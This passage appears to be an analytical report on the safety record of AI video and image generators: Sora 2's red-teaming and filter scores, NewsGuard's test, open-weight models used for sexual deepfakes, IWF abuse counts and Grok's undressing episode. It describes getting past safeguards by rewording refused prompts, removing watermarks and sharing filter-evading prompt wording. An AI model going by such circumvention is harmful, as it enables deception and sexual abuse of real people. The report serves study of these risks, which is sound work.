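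The model powered a new iPhone app, also called Sora, where people could scroll through ten-second AI videos, comment on them and make their own versions. The app opened in the United States and Canada, and users needed an invitation, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) reports that it had over 164,000 downloads within three days. It had a million within five days, according to Rubinson and Chomnalez's *OpenAI's Sora* (2025), written for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Some of those people were presumably still waiting for an invitation, but the audience was already far larger than the 300 or so artists who tried the first Sora before its release.

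### The testing before launch

Both OpenAI's own staff and outsiders red-teamed Sora 2 before its release. The outsiders came from OpenAI's Red Team Network, a pool of specialists who test its models. They tried to make sexual, violent and extremist videos and political propaganda, uploaded forbidden material, and tested the protections for teenagers and for people's likenesses. OpenAI then adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds, much as it had after testing the first Sora.

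The development team had also spent several months playing with the app's main feature, which puts the user into a video. All of OpenAI's staff got the app a week before the public did, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

OpenAI doesn't say in the system card how many outsiders tested Sora 2, how long they had or how many videos they made. They may have had more or less time than the three months that outside red teamers spent with the first Sora product. Comparing the two launches can therefore show something about public previews, but very little about the length of testing.

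Sora 2 may also have benefited from the first Sora's preview. Testers of the first Sora had found that they could turn harmless uploads into forbidden videos by editing them step by step, and Sora 2 launched without video uploads. OpenAI doesn't give that finding as its reason. But if the finding did lead OpenAI to leave out uploads, the preview made Sora 2 safer, and a simple comparison of the two models would understate the preview's effect.

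### What OpenAI kept and what it added

Sora 2 kept the basic system of overlapping checks on prompts, uploads and finished videos, C2PA metadata, user reports, human reviewers and scanning for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI changed several of the rules around these safeguards.

| | First Sora at launch | Sora 2 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 13, with stricter limits for under-18s |
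| Uploading pictures of real people | Small pilot group | Blocked |
| Uploading videos | Allowed | Blocked |
| Using a real person's likeness with consent | No dedicated system | "Cameos" |
| Visible watermark | Optional for paying users | On every video |
| Final check by a language model | Customised GPT filter | Reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content rules |
| Speech | None | OpenAI scanned transcripts |
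| Sharing | Public feeds of users' clips | Social feed with comments, messages and remixes |

The most original safeguard was the cameo, which OpenAI later renamed a "character". To create one, a user made a short video and audio recording in the app, which confirmed their identity and captured their face and voice. They could then choose who else could put them in videos, and could see and delete any video that included them, even unpublished drafts. Requiring a recording is a much stronger safeguard than requiring a ticked box, because someone who only has a photograph of a classmate can't make the recording.

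Someone who consents to all users using their cameo may still object to a video that humiliates them. At launch, users could set preferences for how their cameo behaved, such as always wearing a fedora. By March 2026, according to OpenAI, they could also turn on a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

Scanning transcripts was necessary once the videos had sound, but a transcript records only the words, so it can show that a character is threatening somebody but not that the character's voice imitates a particular person's. OpenAI conceded in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that perfect protection for audio was difficult.

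### Sora 2's test scores

To test the finished filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red teamers who were trying to break its rules. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 that carries out every request, then measured how many of the forbidden videos its output checks would block. The checks blocked 96.04% of sexual content that didn't use a real person's likeness and 98.40% of sexual content that did. Rates for the other categories ranged from 95.10% for violence and gore to 99.70% for self-harm.

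OpenAI also published the share of harmless videos that the checks let through, which it hadn't done for the first Sora. The self-harm filter caught the largest share of forbidden videos but also wrongly blocked the largest share of harmless ones, 5.4%. Although Sora 2 had no public preview and the first Sora had one for ten months, OpenAI disclosed more about Sora 2's filters.

The first Sora's 97.59% and Sora 2's 96.04% cover different checks, so the lower figure doesn't show that the filters got worse. The older figure covers the whole chain of checks, in which prompt and upload filters did almost all of the blocking, while the newer one covers only the checks on finished videos. If Sora 2's prompt filters had already stopped nine out of ten of these requests, and the output checks missed 3.96% of the rest, only about 0.4% would have got through. Red teamers wrote the test prompts for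 Sora 2, whereas the first Sora's test also used artists' requests and prompts from a language model, which were probably easier to catch.

### NewsGuard's test

None of OpenAI's published categories covers ordinary false news, such as a clip of a company spokesperson announcing something that never happened. On 14 October, two weeks after the launch, two NewsGuard analysts tested whether Sora would produce such clips. They took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse to depict them. They typed each claim into the app as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, reworded the prompt up to twice.

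Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Rewording the prompt worked for five of the nine claims Sora had first refused. Sora produced videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including scenes of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Most of the 16 videos looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading the false claim. Each video typically took less than five minutes to make.

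Sora refused to make videos of two false medical claims, a conspiracy theory about an attack on a British synagogue, and a claim that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. NewsGuard couldn't work out why it refused these and accepted the others. Fake videos of police pepper-spraying protesters had gone viral days earlier, so OpenAI may have tightened its filter for such videos in response.

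The analysts then tried a free online tool that removed Sora's watermark in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur where the logo had been. When NewsGuard asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson described the company's watermarks, metadata and internal search tools but didn't address how easily people could remove the visible mark.

NewsGuard also found that on 10 October, Sora made videos resembling President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine when analysts described him without naming him. The same prompt failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have fixed this weakness within five days, though a generator's results also vary from one attempt to the next.

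Twenty claims is a small sample, and even if NewsGuard had drawn them at random from a large pool of similar claims, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The result also applies only to the app. OpenAI opened Sora 2 to outside developers on 6 October, according to TechInformed, and *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* points out that a model can behave differently outside the app, because an app adds its own layers of rules. But the test is good evidence that an unskilled person could make false news clips with Sora within minutes, which is what matters for casual deception.

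There is no matching test of the first Sora, so nobody can say whether 80% was an improvement. Even an identical test would have been hard to interpret, because the first Sora's videos were silent.

### Fake police, real viewers

The most popular videos in the app's first weeks included fake security footage of a famous technology executive shoplifting and a clip of Ronald McDonald in a police chase, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley's hottest new social network* (2025). Few people would have believed the Ronald McDonald clip, but the trouble began when more plausible ones spread outside the app.

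By 5 October, a video circulating on Instagram showed chihuahuas being seized by officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The video began as satire, and early copies carried Sora's watermark, but Malashenko (2025), in *Videos Of ICE Taking Away Cats And Dogs Are NOT Real*, had to explain to readers that it was fake.

The pepper-spray videos appeared in the same week. NewsGuard identified three that together drew millions of views, and many viewers believed they were real despite the watermark. Futurism's *Manufacturing Brainrot* quotes commenters celebrating the fake arrests. On 10 October a Facebook user posted a collage of 13 clips that included some of Sora's pepper-spray scenes, according to Myth Detector's *Circulating Video Collage of Police-Protester Clashes Includes AI-Generated Footage*.

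Immigration raids remained a popular subject. One clip described in 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* had 4 million views, even though one officer's badge read "POICE" and another officer walked sideways with one leg passing through the other. In December, Lead Stories' *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (2025) traced a series of fake arrests to a TikTok user with at least two Sora accounts. By early March 2026, a broadcaster had apologised for showing a Sora clip of children clinging to their mother as ICE arrested her. Euronews reported that the watermark was visible in that clip too.

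These cases confirm that Sora 2 was widely used to deceive, or at least that its videos deceived many people. They don't show how common misuse was, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many videos people made. View counts are also a poor measure of harm, because some viewers recognise a fake and share it as a joke, and others already believed what the clip appeared to show. The broadcaster's mistake is more worrying, because its journalists had a professional duty to check.

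Chatbots were little help in checking whether a Sora video was real if it had no watermark. In a later NewsGuard test, analysts showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos without watermarks and asked whether they were real or AI-generated. OpenAI's own ChatGPT failed to recognize the videos as fake 92.5% of the time, xAI's Grok 95% and Google's Gemini 78%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. When the watermark was visible, ChatGPT's failure rate fell to 7.5% and Gemini's to zero.

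### The dead, the famous and the young

OpenAI had promised to block videos of real people who hadn't agreed to appear, and its system card made no exception for the dead. Users still made videos of Robin Williams, Malcolm X and others, whose families soon complained in public. By 13 October, OpenAI was letting relatives of "recently deceased" public figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses, according to press reports listed in the OECD's *OpenAI's Sora Sparks Deepfake Crisis and Emotional Harm*. The response was quick, but it relied on families to object and came too late to recall videos already on other sites.

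Living performers also complained. After users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, OpenAI agreed with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two large talent agencies to strengthen its protections, according to *OpenAI Partners with Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA to Strengthen Sora 2 Guardrails*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that the tighter rules on celebrities reduced interest in the app. If so, some of Sora's early popularity came from videos that broke OpenAI's rules, which gave the company a commercial reason not to enforce them too strictly.

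Much less is known about abuse involving children. OpenAI applied tighter limits to teenagers' accounts and to any upload that appeared to show a minor, but its launch documents include no counts of blocked attempts or confirmed cases. An AI-written entry in the OECD's list mentions synthetic child sexual abuse material in connection with Sora but describes no case, so it is hardly evidence of how often this happened.

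OpenAI loosened its rules on pictures of children. It had blocked the first Sora from animating any photograph in which the system detected someone under 18. On 23 March 2026, OpenAI announced that users could upload pictures of family and friends who had consented. This included pictures of children, subject to stricter moderation and a permanent watermark on anything shared. The company published no test results for this change. In the same announcement, it promised visible watermarks on "many" videos, although at launch it had promised them on all. As with the first Sora, OpenAI weakened a safeguard while trying to make the product more useful.

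### Influence operations

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report contains a confirmed case involving Sora. A group probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, and for accounts that declared no link to the network. One of the users also made Sora videos promoting the Rybar brand. OpenAI banned the group's accounts, but doesn't say how many videos the user made or how many people saw them.

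The same case suggests that Sora added little to the group's reach, because Rybar already had an audience, which most propagandists lack. Six accounts posted messages that ChatGPT had written in a single batch. A message from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. These were written posts, though, and a striking video might spread further regardless of who posted it, as the fake arrests did.

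Two other cases in the report show determined users turning to other means when OpenAI's products don't suit them. In October 2025 someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's help. In the other case, people posing as a consulting firm asked how to install a program that swaps faces in live video. Sora could make only pre-recorded clips, so denying them access to it would have made no difference.

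### What a preview could have caught

Two analysts found out how readily Sora made false news clips by giving it 20 prompts. A few dozen testers with the same assignment could have found this out before the launch. They could also have tried to remove the watermark and asked for videos of dead celebrities, which was one of the first things the public thought of.

But finding a problem early helps only if the company decides to fix it. WITNESS had warned OpenAI in December 2024 that misleading footage needn't contain anything forbidden, so the company had nine months' notice of the problem NewsGuard found. OpenAI could also have blocked videos of dead celebrities from the start. A longer preview might have made the likely complaints clearer, but OpenAI may have accepted these risks to release a more entertaining app.

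Other problems depended on a large audience. A private test would not have produced a Facebook account that posted fake videos of raids to attract views, or a newsroom that mistook one of those videos for real footage. According to The Decoder, free services for removing Sora's watermark appeared within weeks of the launch, presumably because many people suddenly wanted them.

Strangers could also learn from each other in the app's comments. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) analysed comments on Sora videos. Some users shared prompt wording for getting past the filters, while others criticised people for misusing real people's images. A filter that holds against one persistent tester may fail sooner against thousands of users who share their results, and a preview with a few hundred participants would show only the beginning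 of this.

A gradual launch suits such problems better than a long closed preview. OpenAI did start by requiring invitations and limiting the app to two countries, but a million downloads in five days left little time to learn from one group before admitting the next. If it had kept the app to, say, 20,000 users for a month, it might have seen the pepper-spray videos and the complaints about dead celebrities while both problems were still small.

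### Why the two Soras are hard to compare

The first Sora was public for almost ten months with hardly any documented misuse, but fake arrest videos made with Sora 2 went viral about a week after its release. The lack of a long preview is only one possible reason for the difference.

Sora 2's videos were more realistic and included speech, which made the newsreaders and shouting protesters possible. It was free and open to teenagers, whereas the first Sora needed a paid subscription. Its feed showed users what others had made and encouraged them to copy it. By the autumn of 2025, immigration raids had also become a bitter political subject, so clips of them had a ready audience.

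Misuse of Sora 2 was also easier to recognise. At first, every video carried a moving logo, and most of the fact-checks relied on it. Subscribers to the first Sora could download clips without a visible mark, so a fake from that model was much more likely to circulate without anyone identifying its source. Some of the increase in recorded misuse must therefore be due to better labelling.

Growth in the audience could have hidden even a large improvement in the filters. Suppose the share of harmful requests that got through had halved, but people made 100 times as many of them. There would be 50 times as many harmful videos, and the launch would look like a failure of testing. Price, sound and audience are enough to explain most of what happened, and ten more months with invited artists probably would not have prevented the fake arrests.

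### The closure

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and developers lost access to the Sora 2 models on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*.

OpenAI reportedly closed Sora for commercial reasons. It wanted to use Sora's share of its scarce computing power for coding tools and business customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. A spokesperson told Axios that the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world to help train robots. The closure also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney, which had agreed in December to license its characters for Sora videos, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* (2026).

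Misuse may have made Sora less attractive to keep, but there is little sign that it caused the closure. OpenAI had given developers longer videos on 12 March and added an editing tool on 19 March, and it relaxed the rules on uploading pictures of people the day before it announced the closure. A company closing Sora for safety reasons would be very unlikely to relax those rules. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to bring Sora back.

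Sam Gregory of WITNESS argued that the damage would outlast the app because six months of Sora had left people uncertain about what they were seeing, even when it mattered, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. If OpenAI had held Sora 2 back for as long as the first Sora, it would have come out in late July 2026, three months after the app actually closed, so OpenAI might never have released it. That would have prevented every fake arrest video made with Sora 2, but people could still have made such videos with Google's Veo 3, which had been generating video with speech since May 2025.

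## Which tools are used to make sexual deepfake videos?

OpenAI reported that, in its tests, Sora 2's output checks blocked more than 98% of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness. People who want to make such videos use easier options, including open-weight models, websites built on them, and hosted generators with weak filters. Sora and Veo hardly appear in the evidence on sexual deepfakes, though the most detailed study left out almost all hosted models.

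### Counting the open-weight models

That study is by Kamachee and colleagues, who collected their data in autumn 2025. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month and grouped them into ten families. A family includes every version of a model and other people's modified copies of it.

They then looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat servers, but most offered no way to count results for each model. They settled on six Reddit forums with over 100,000 members each, three for sexual material and three for ordinary AI art. They also used CivitAI, a popular site where people share modified models and the pictures and videos made with them, and an archive of CivitAI models.

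This gave three measures: how often each family came up in forum searches, how many modified models were listed on CivitAI and the archive, and how many videos on CivitAI carried each model's tag. Each pair of figures in the table gives the family's share of ordinary content, then of sexual content.

| Model family | Reddit search results | Model listings | CivitAI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
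| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% / 0.2% | 13.6% / 0.7% | No figure |
| Five other families | 36.4% / 7.7% | 10.2% / 7.8% | Under 0.1% / under 0.1% |

To see whether people favoured a model for sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues divided its share of the results on the sexual forums by its share on the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means that the model was more prominent in sexual content than in ordinary content. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.1% of the results on the sexual forums and 15.8% on the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.5.

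For videos on CivitAI, Wan's ratio was only 1.04, because it was used to make 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones. Its large share of the sexual videos is therefore not evidence that it is a specialised tool, since CivitAI's users made nearly all their videos with Wan.

Wan led on some measures, but Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, had a larger share of the results on the sexual forums. It has had more time to accumulate posts, so some of those results may date from before Wan existed.

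Some of the ratios also vary widely between measures. LTX-Video's was 0.04 on Reddit but 2.33 for model listings. The search terms may be part of the reason, since "Cosmos" and "mochi" are also ordinary words. A picture of a galaxy or a Japanese rice cake could count as non-sexual use of a video generator, which would make those two models look less popular for sexual content than they were. Such errors are less likely to explain Wan's large share on all three measures.

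The figures don't measure Wan's share of non-consensual videos. Kamachee and colleagues used sexual content in general as a proxy, because searching for non-consensual intimate imagery would have raised legal and ethical problems. Some of what they counted shows invented adults or people who agreed to appear. A search result may also be a question or complaint about a model rather than a video made with it. They also left out tools that turn image generators into crude video generators, although these tools produce a substantial fraction of the AI videos online.

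Reporting from user communities supports the finding about Wan. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reports that hobbyists began making pornography with Wan 2.1 within about 24 hours of its release and soon shared dozens of short videos. In a separate channel for non-consensual material, where Tencent's HunyuanVideo was already popular, users were enthusiastic about Wan, and one said someone had already made a sexual LoRA for it. A developer that waits until after release to see how people misuse an open-weight model will therefore find out very quickly, but it can't take the model back by then.

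### From a model to an undressing website

People can abuse an open-weight model without downloading it. After a developer publishes the weights, some people fine-tune the model for sexual content and upload the result to sites such as CivitAI. Others build the model into apps that "undress" the person in a photograph. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

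These services share features of both hosted and open tools. People use an undressing website like any other hosted generator, but its owner has chosen not to filter requests, and if it runs on an open-weight model, the model's developer can't shut it down. When artists shared their access to Sora, OpenAI could cut them off within hours, whereas Alibaba has no similar control over a website that runs its own copy of Wan.

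Sites that distribute models can still make abuse easier or harder. CivitAI reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRAs there in 2024. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, it banned models designed to reproduce real people. Users then organised an effort to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

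The ban removed the models from the place where most people would have looked, but the models still exist. Nobody has measured how many users gave up and how many followed the models to their new location. The effect probably differed between dedicated hobbyists, who had helped to save the files, and people with only a passing interest.

### What filtering the training data achieved

Stability AI's image generators offer the best evidence on whether developers can make an open-weight model less useful for sexual abuse. The company removed adult material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Searches for sexual images returned 128 results for that version, compared with more than 179,000 for the first versions.

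That comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering, because far fewer people used version 2 for anything. Kamachee and colleagues also counted modified models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of filtering from that of lower use. CivitAI had 37,075 sexual models based on the first versions and 186 based on version 2, or 199 times as many for the first versions. There were 49 sexual models per 100 ordinary ones for the first versions, and 20 per 100 for version 2. These ratios imply that the first versions had about 76,000 ordinary models and version 2 had 930, so the first versions also had about 81 times as many ordinary models.

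Most of the 199-fold gap therefore reflects version 2's general unpopularity. Relative to the number of ordinary models, sexual models were about two and a half times less common, a much smaller success.

However, version 2 was unpopular partly because of its filtering. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't generate sexual content. If many people left for that reason, the true effect of the filtering was larger than two and a half times, though certainly smaller than 199 times. People who left could also go back to the first versions, which anyone could still download. The filtering may have kept misusers away from version 2 without reducing the number of sexual images much.

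People widely use Alibaba's Wan model for pornography, even though Alibaba wrote in its technical report that it had scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. Alibaba didn't explain how strict the filter was, and it didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the filter left enough sexual material for the model to learn from, or whether it worked and hobbyists used LoRAs to add back what was missing.

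### What developers disclosed

Like Alibaba, other developers revealed little. Kamachee and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in what the developers of the ten families had published, mainly technical reports.

| Safeguard | Families whose developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or other curation of training data | 4 of 10 |
| Training that suppresses sexual content or resists tampering | 1 of 10 |
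| Tests of whether the model can make sexual content | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |

The developers mentioned safeguards in only 11 of 50 possible cases, often in less than a paragraph. The most common safeguard, a licence, was among the weakest because it does little to restrain someone who makes abusive videos anonymously on their own computer. Nvidia's Cosmos did best, with three of the five safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues asked all the developers for more information and received one short reply, from the CogVideoX team, which said it had done some filtering and testing.

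OpenAI and Google each published at least some account of how they had tested their video models. Most of the open-weight developers published nothing on the subject, so outsiders can't tell which safeguards worked. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't write about, and Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, although several of the models come from China.

Nobody mentioned testing a model that had been fine-tuned to produce sexual content. Red teamers can learn a lot about a hosted model by prompting it, because customers will use it the same way, but for an open-weight model they also need to know how easily a user could retrain it. Researchers have begun to develop defences against retraining. In one experiment that Kamachee and colleagues cite, an image generator resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images but could still learn from harmless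 ones.

Developers of open-weight models can also stage their releases. They could first run the model on their own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only after seeing what people tried to do. Such a delay would arguably be more useful than Sora's, because OpenAI could keep changing Sora's filters after the launch, while Alibaba had only one chance to decide what went into Wan's weights.

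### Hosted generators without basic filters

Hosted models can also produce large amounts of NCII if their owners don't filter them properly. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* investigated communities that make and share such videos, and found that several hosted generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked the most basic protections. To make a video, a user needed only one picture of a person and a short description of a sexual act.

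404 Media also found that people made most of these videos with mainstream tools from companies that had raised millions of dollars from investors. Other users preferred free models that they could run themselves, which took more skill. The wide use of mainstream tools makes it harder to conclude that open-weight models are the main source of sexual deepfake videos. Kamachee and colleagues compared open-weight models only with one another, so even if Wan dominated their sample, hosted generators could have produced more videos overall.

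The two findings also come from different times. A community may use a hosted service with weak safeguards, then move to open-weight models when the company adds filters. Or newcomers may use hosted tools while experienced hobbyists run open-weight models themselves. No study has followed the same users long enough to show how often they switch.

Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the necessary filters were well known. He pointed to OpenAI's DALL·E, which checked both the user's request and the finished image. Researchers got some sexual images from DALL·E 2 after its release in 2022, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make non-consensual intimate images on a large scale. Stable Diffusion, which came out four months later with a filter that users could switch off, became a common tool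 for making such images.

The contrast is good evidence that a filtered hosted model attracts less of this abuse, although the filters are not the only difference. People could also fine-tune Stable Diffusion to depict a particular person, which OpenAI didn't allow with DALL·E 2. The Chinese video companies didn't need ten months of red teaming to learn that a generator without a nudity filter would produce nude videos, and they could have blocked them with methods that were already standard.

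### What the Internet Watch Foundation sees

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has the best information on sexual fakes of children. It counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. According to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the others.

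AI videos of child sexual abuse became much more realistic between early 2024 and 2025. The first ones that IWF analysts saw, in early 2024, put a child's face onto existing adult pornography. Soon afterwards they found a fully synthetic one, which looked more like a choppy series of photographs than a video. By 2025, offenders were making realistic videos of known victims in scenes that had never happened.

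The count of still images rose more slowly, but it is still rising. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in the whole of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The increase of 40% compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate had in fact almost tripled. (IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher total for 2025, 4,586, which makes little difference to the trend.)

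These counts depend on where analysts look and what they count. The number of AI videos rose about 265-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the number of reports that contained realistic AI material rose about 2.5-fold, from 193 to 491, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can lead to a page with many videos. In the first half of 2025, the IWF found 1,286 videos on 210 web pages, according to The Japan Times (2025). Finding a single collection of 500 videos would raise the year's total by about 15%, even if one person had made them all.

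The IWF also misses a lot of material because offenders keep models and videos on their own computers and exchange them over encrypted networks that analysts can't see. As the fakes improve, analysts may also mistake some for real footage. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that its experts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened. A count of AI videos could therefore rise because analysts searched harder, or fall because the fakes became too good to recognise.

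The number of reports from children depends less on how hard analysts search. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in 2026 about images that children believed were fake or altered, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 397. Together with the IWF's other figures, this makes it very likely that the abuse itself is increasing, although more children may also have heard of the service.

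IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who make abuse material, because the models run offline and nobody checks the prompts. In December 2025, analysts examined a dark-web forum where offenders were sharing 202 custom models, including some trained to reproduce known victims. Members of such forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban people who try to use these services for abuse material.

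These offenders are unusually careful, though, and forums where people discuss their technique are likely to attract the more skilled. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes many of the images as made with powerful hardware and methods that can take months to learn. But the IWF has also found numerous websites that turn one photograph of a child into an abuse video and require no skill. It doesn't report how many of its 3,443 videos came from each kind of tool. In South Korea, where people spread thousands of sexual deepfakes through messaging groups in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. They had probably thought less about avoiding surveillance than the members of a dark-web forum.

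### Grok, a hosted model with permissive rules

Grok is an example of how much abuse a hosted model can produce when its owner allows sexual content and gives it a large audience. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where the chatbot has a public account. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material, according to TechSpot.

Three months later, Kamachee and colleagues compared Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, with the open-weight models on Reddit. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the discussions on the sexual forums. It had 58 sexual results for every 100 ordinary ones, while Wan had 139 and Stable Video Diffusion had 104. Based on their numbers, the ten open-weight families averaged about 55, so Grok was roughly as prominent on the sexual forums as on the ordinary ones, although Kamachee and colleagues stress how much lower its figure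 was than those for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion.

At the end of December, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people. They could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to remove her clothes or put her in a bikini, and the chatbot would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

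Researchers disagree about how many were sexual, partly because they used different definitions. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times had AI models examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 53% of about 20,000 images from the last week of December and the first day of January showed people in minimal clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period as sexualised, which implies about three million such images. But it included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

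The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the organisation estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 by chance alone. The researchers also used AI to help classify the images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and a 17-year-old can be hard to tell from a young adult.

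Some users edited photographs of themselves, as Musk had done, so not all of these pictures were non-consensual. Most of the count is also still images rather than videos, and a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is less extreme than a fake pornographic film. Even so, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day by the lower estimate, while one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Many of the women in Grok's images were ordinary users of X who could see what strangers had done to their photographs.

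Before Grok, anyone who wanted a sexual deepfake picture had to find an undressing website or learn to run a model. With Grok, they could copy requests they saw other people make on X. The public setting probably mattered as much as the model's quality, because it gave people who only wanted to humiliate someone an immediate audience.

xAI could have prevented much of this without a long preview. A tester who tried the editing feature on a photograph of a clothed stranger would have found the problem in minutes, and the company already knew that people wanted sexual images from Grok because it had built a mode for them. More testing helps only if the developer regards the result as a failure.

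Because xAI ran the model itself, it could also reduce the abuse quickly. On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week it blocked requests to Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis, but it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

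But xAI didn't apply the same restrictions to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private and researchers can't count them. The IWF found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. Reuters could still get sexual deepfakes from Grok in early February, according to Social Media Today. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, and xAI removed the ones it had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

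## Did anyone use the time that waiting bought?

OpenAI hoped its previews would warn people as well as test its models. In June 2024 it gave four aims for the Voice Engine preview: that banks stop accepting voices as passwords, policymakers explore ways to protect people's voices, the public learn what AI can fake, and technology companies adopt better ways to trace where recordings and videos come from. Elections were another concern, because dozens of countries were voting that year.

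Such a warning could reduce harm even if nobody misused the delayed model. Institutions made some of these preparations, but mostly late and usually in response to something other than a preview.

### Fakes in the 2024 elections

OpenAI released Sora five weeks after the US presidential election, so the public couldn't use it to make fakes during the campaign. How much difference that made depends partly on what people did with the tools they already had.

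In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and, for those that were, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or video editor.

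Half of the cases, 39, were not deceptive. Many came from campaigns that were improving their own material, and one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses and 35 were attempts to mislead voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. At $300 each, the 39 deceptive items would have cost less than $12,000 in total.

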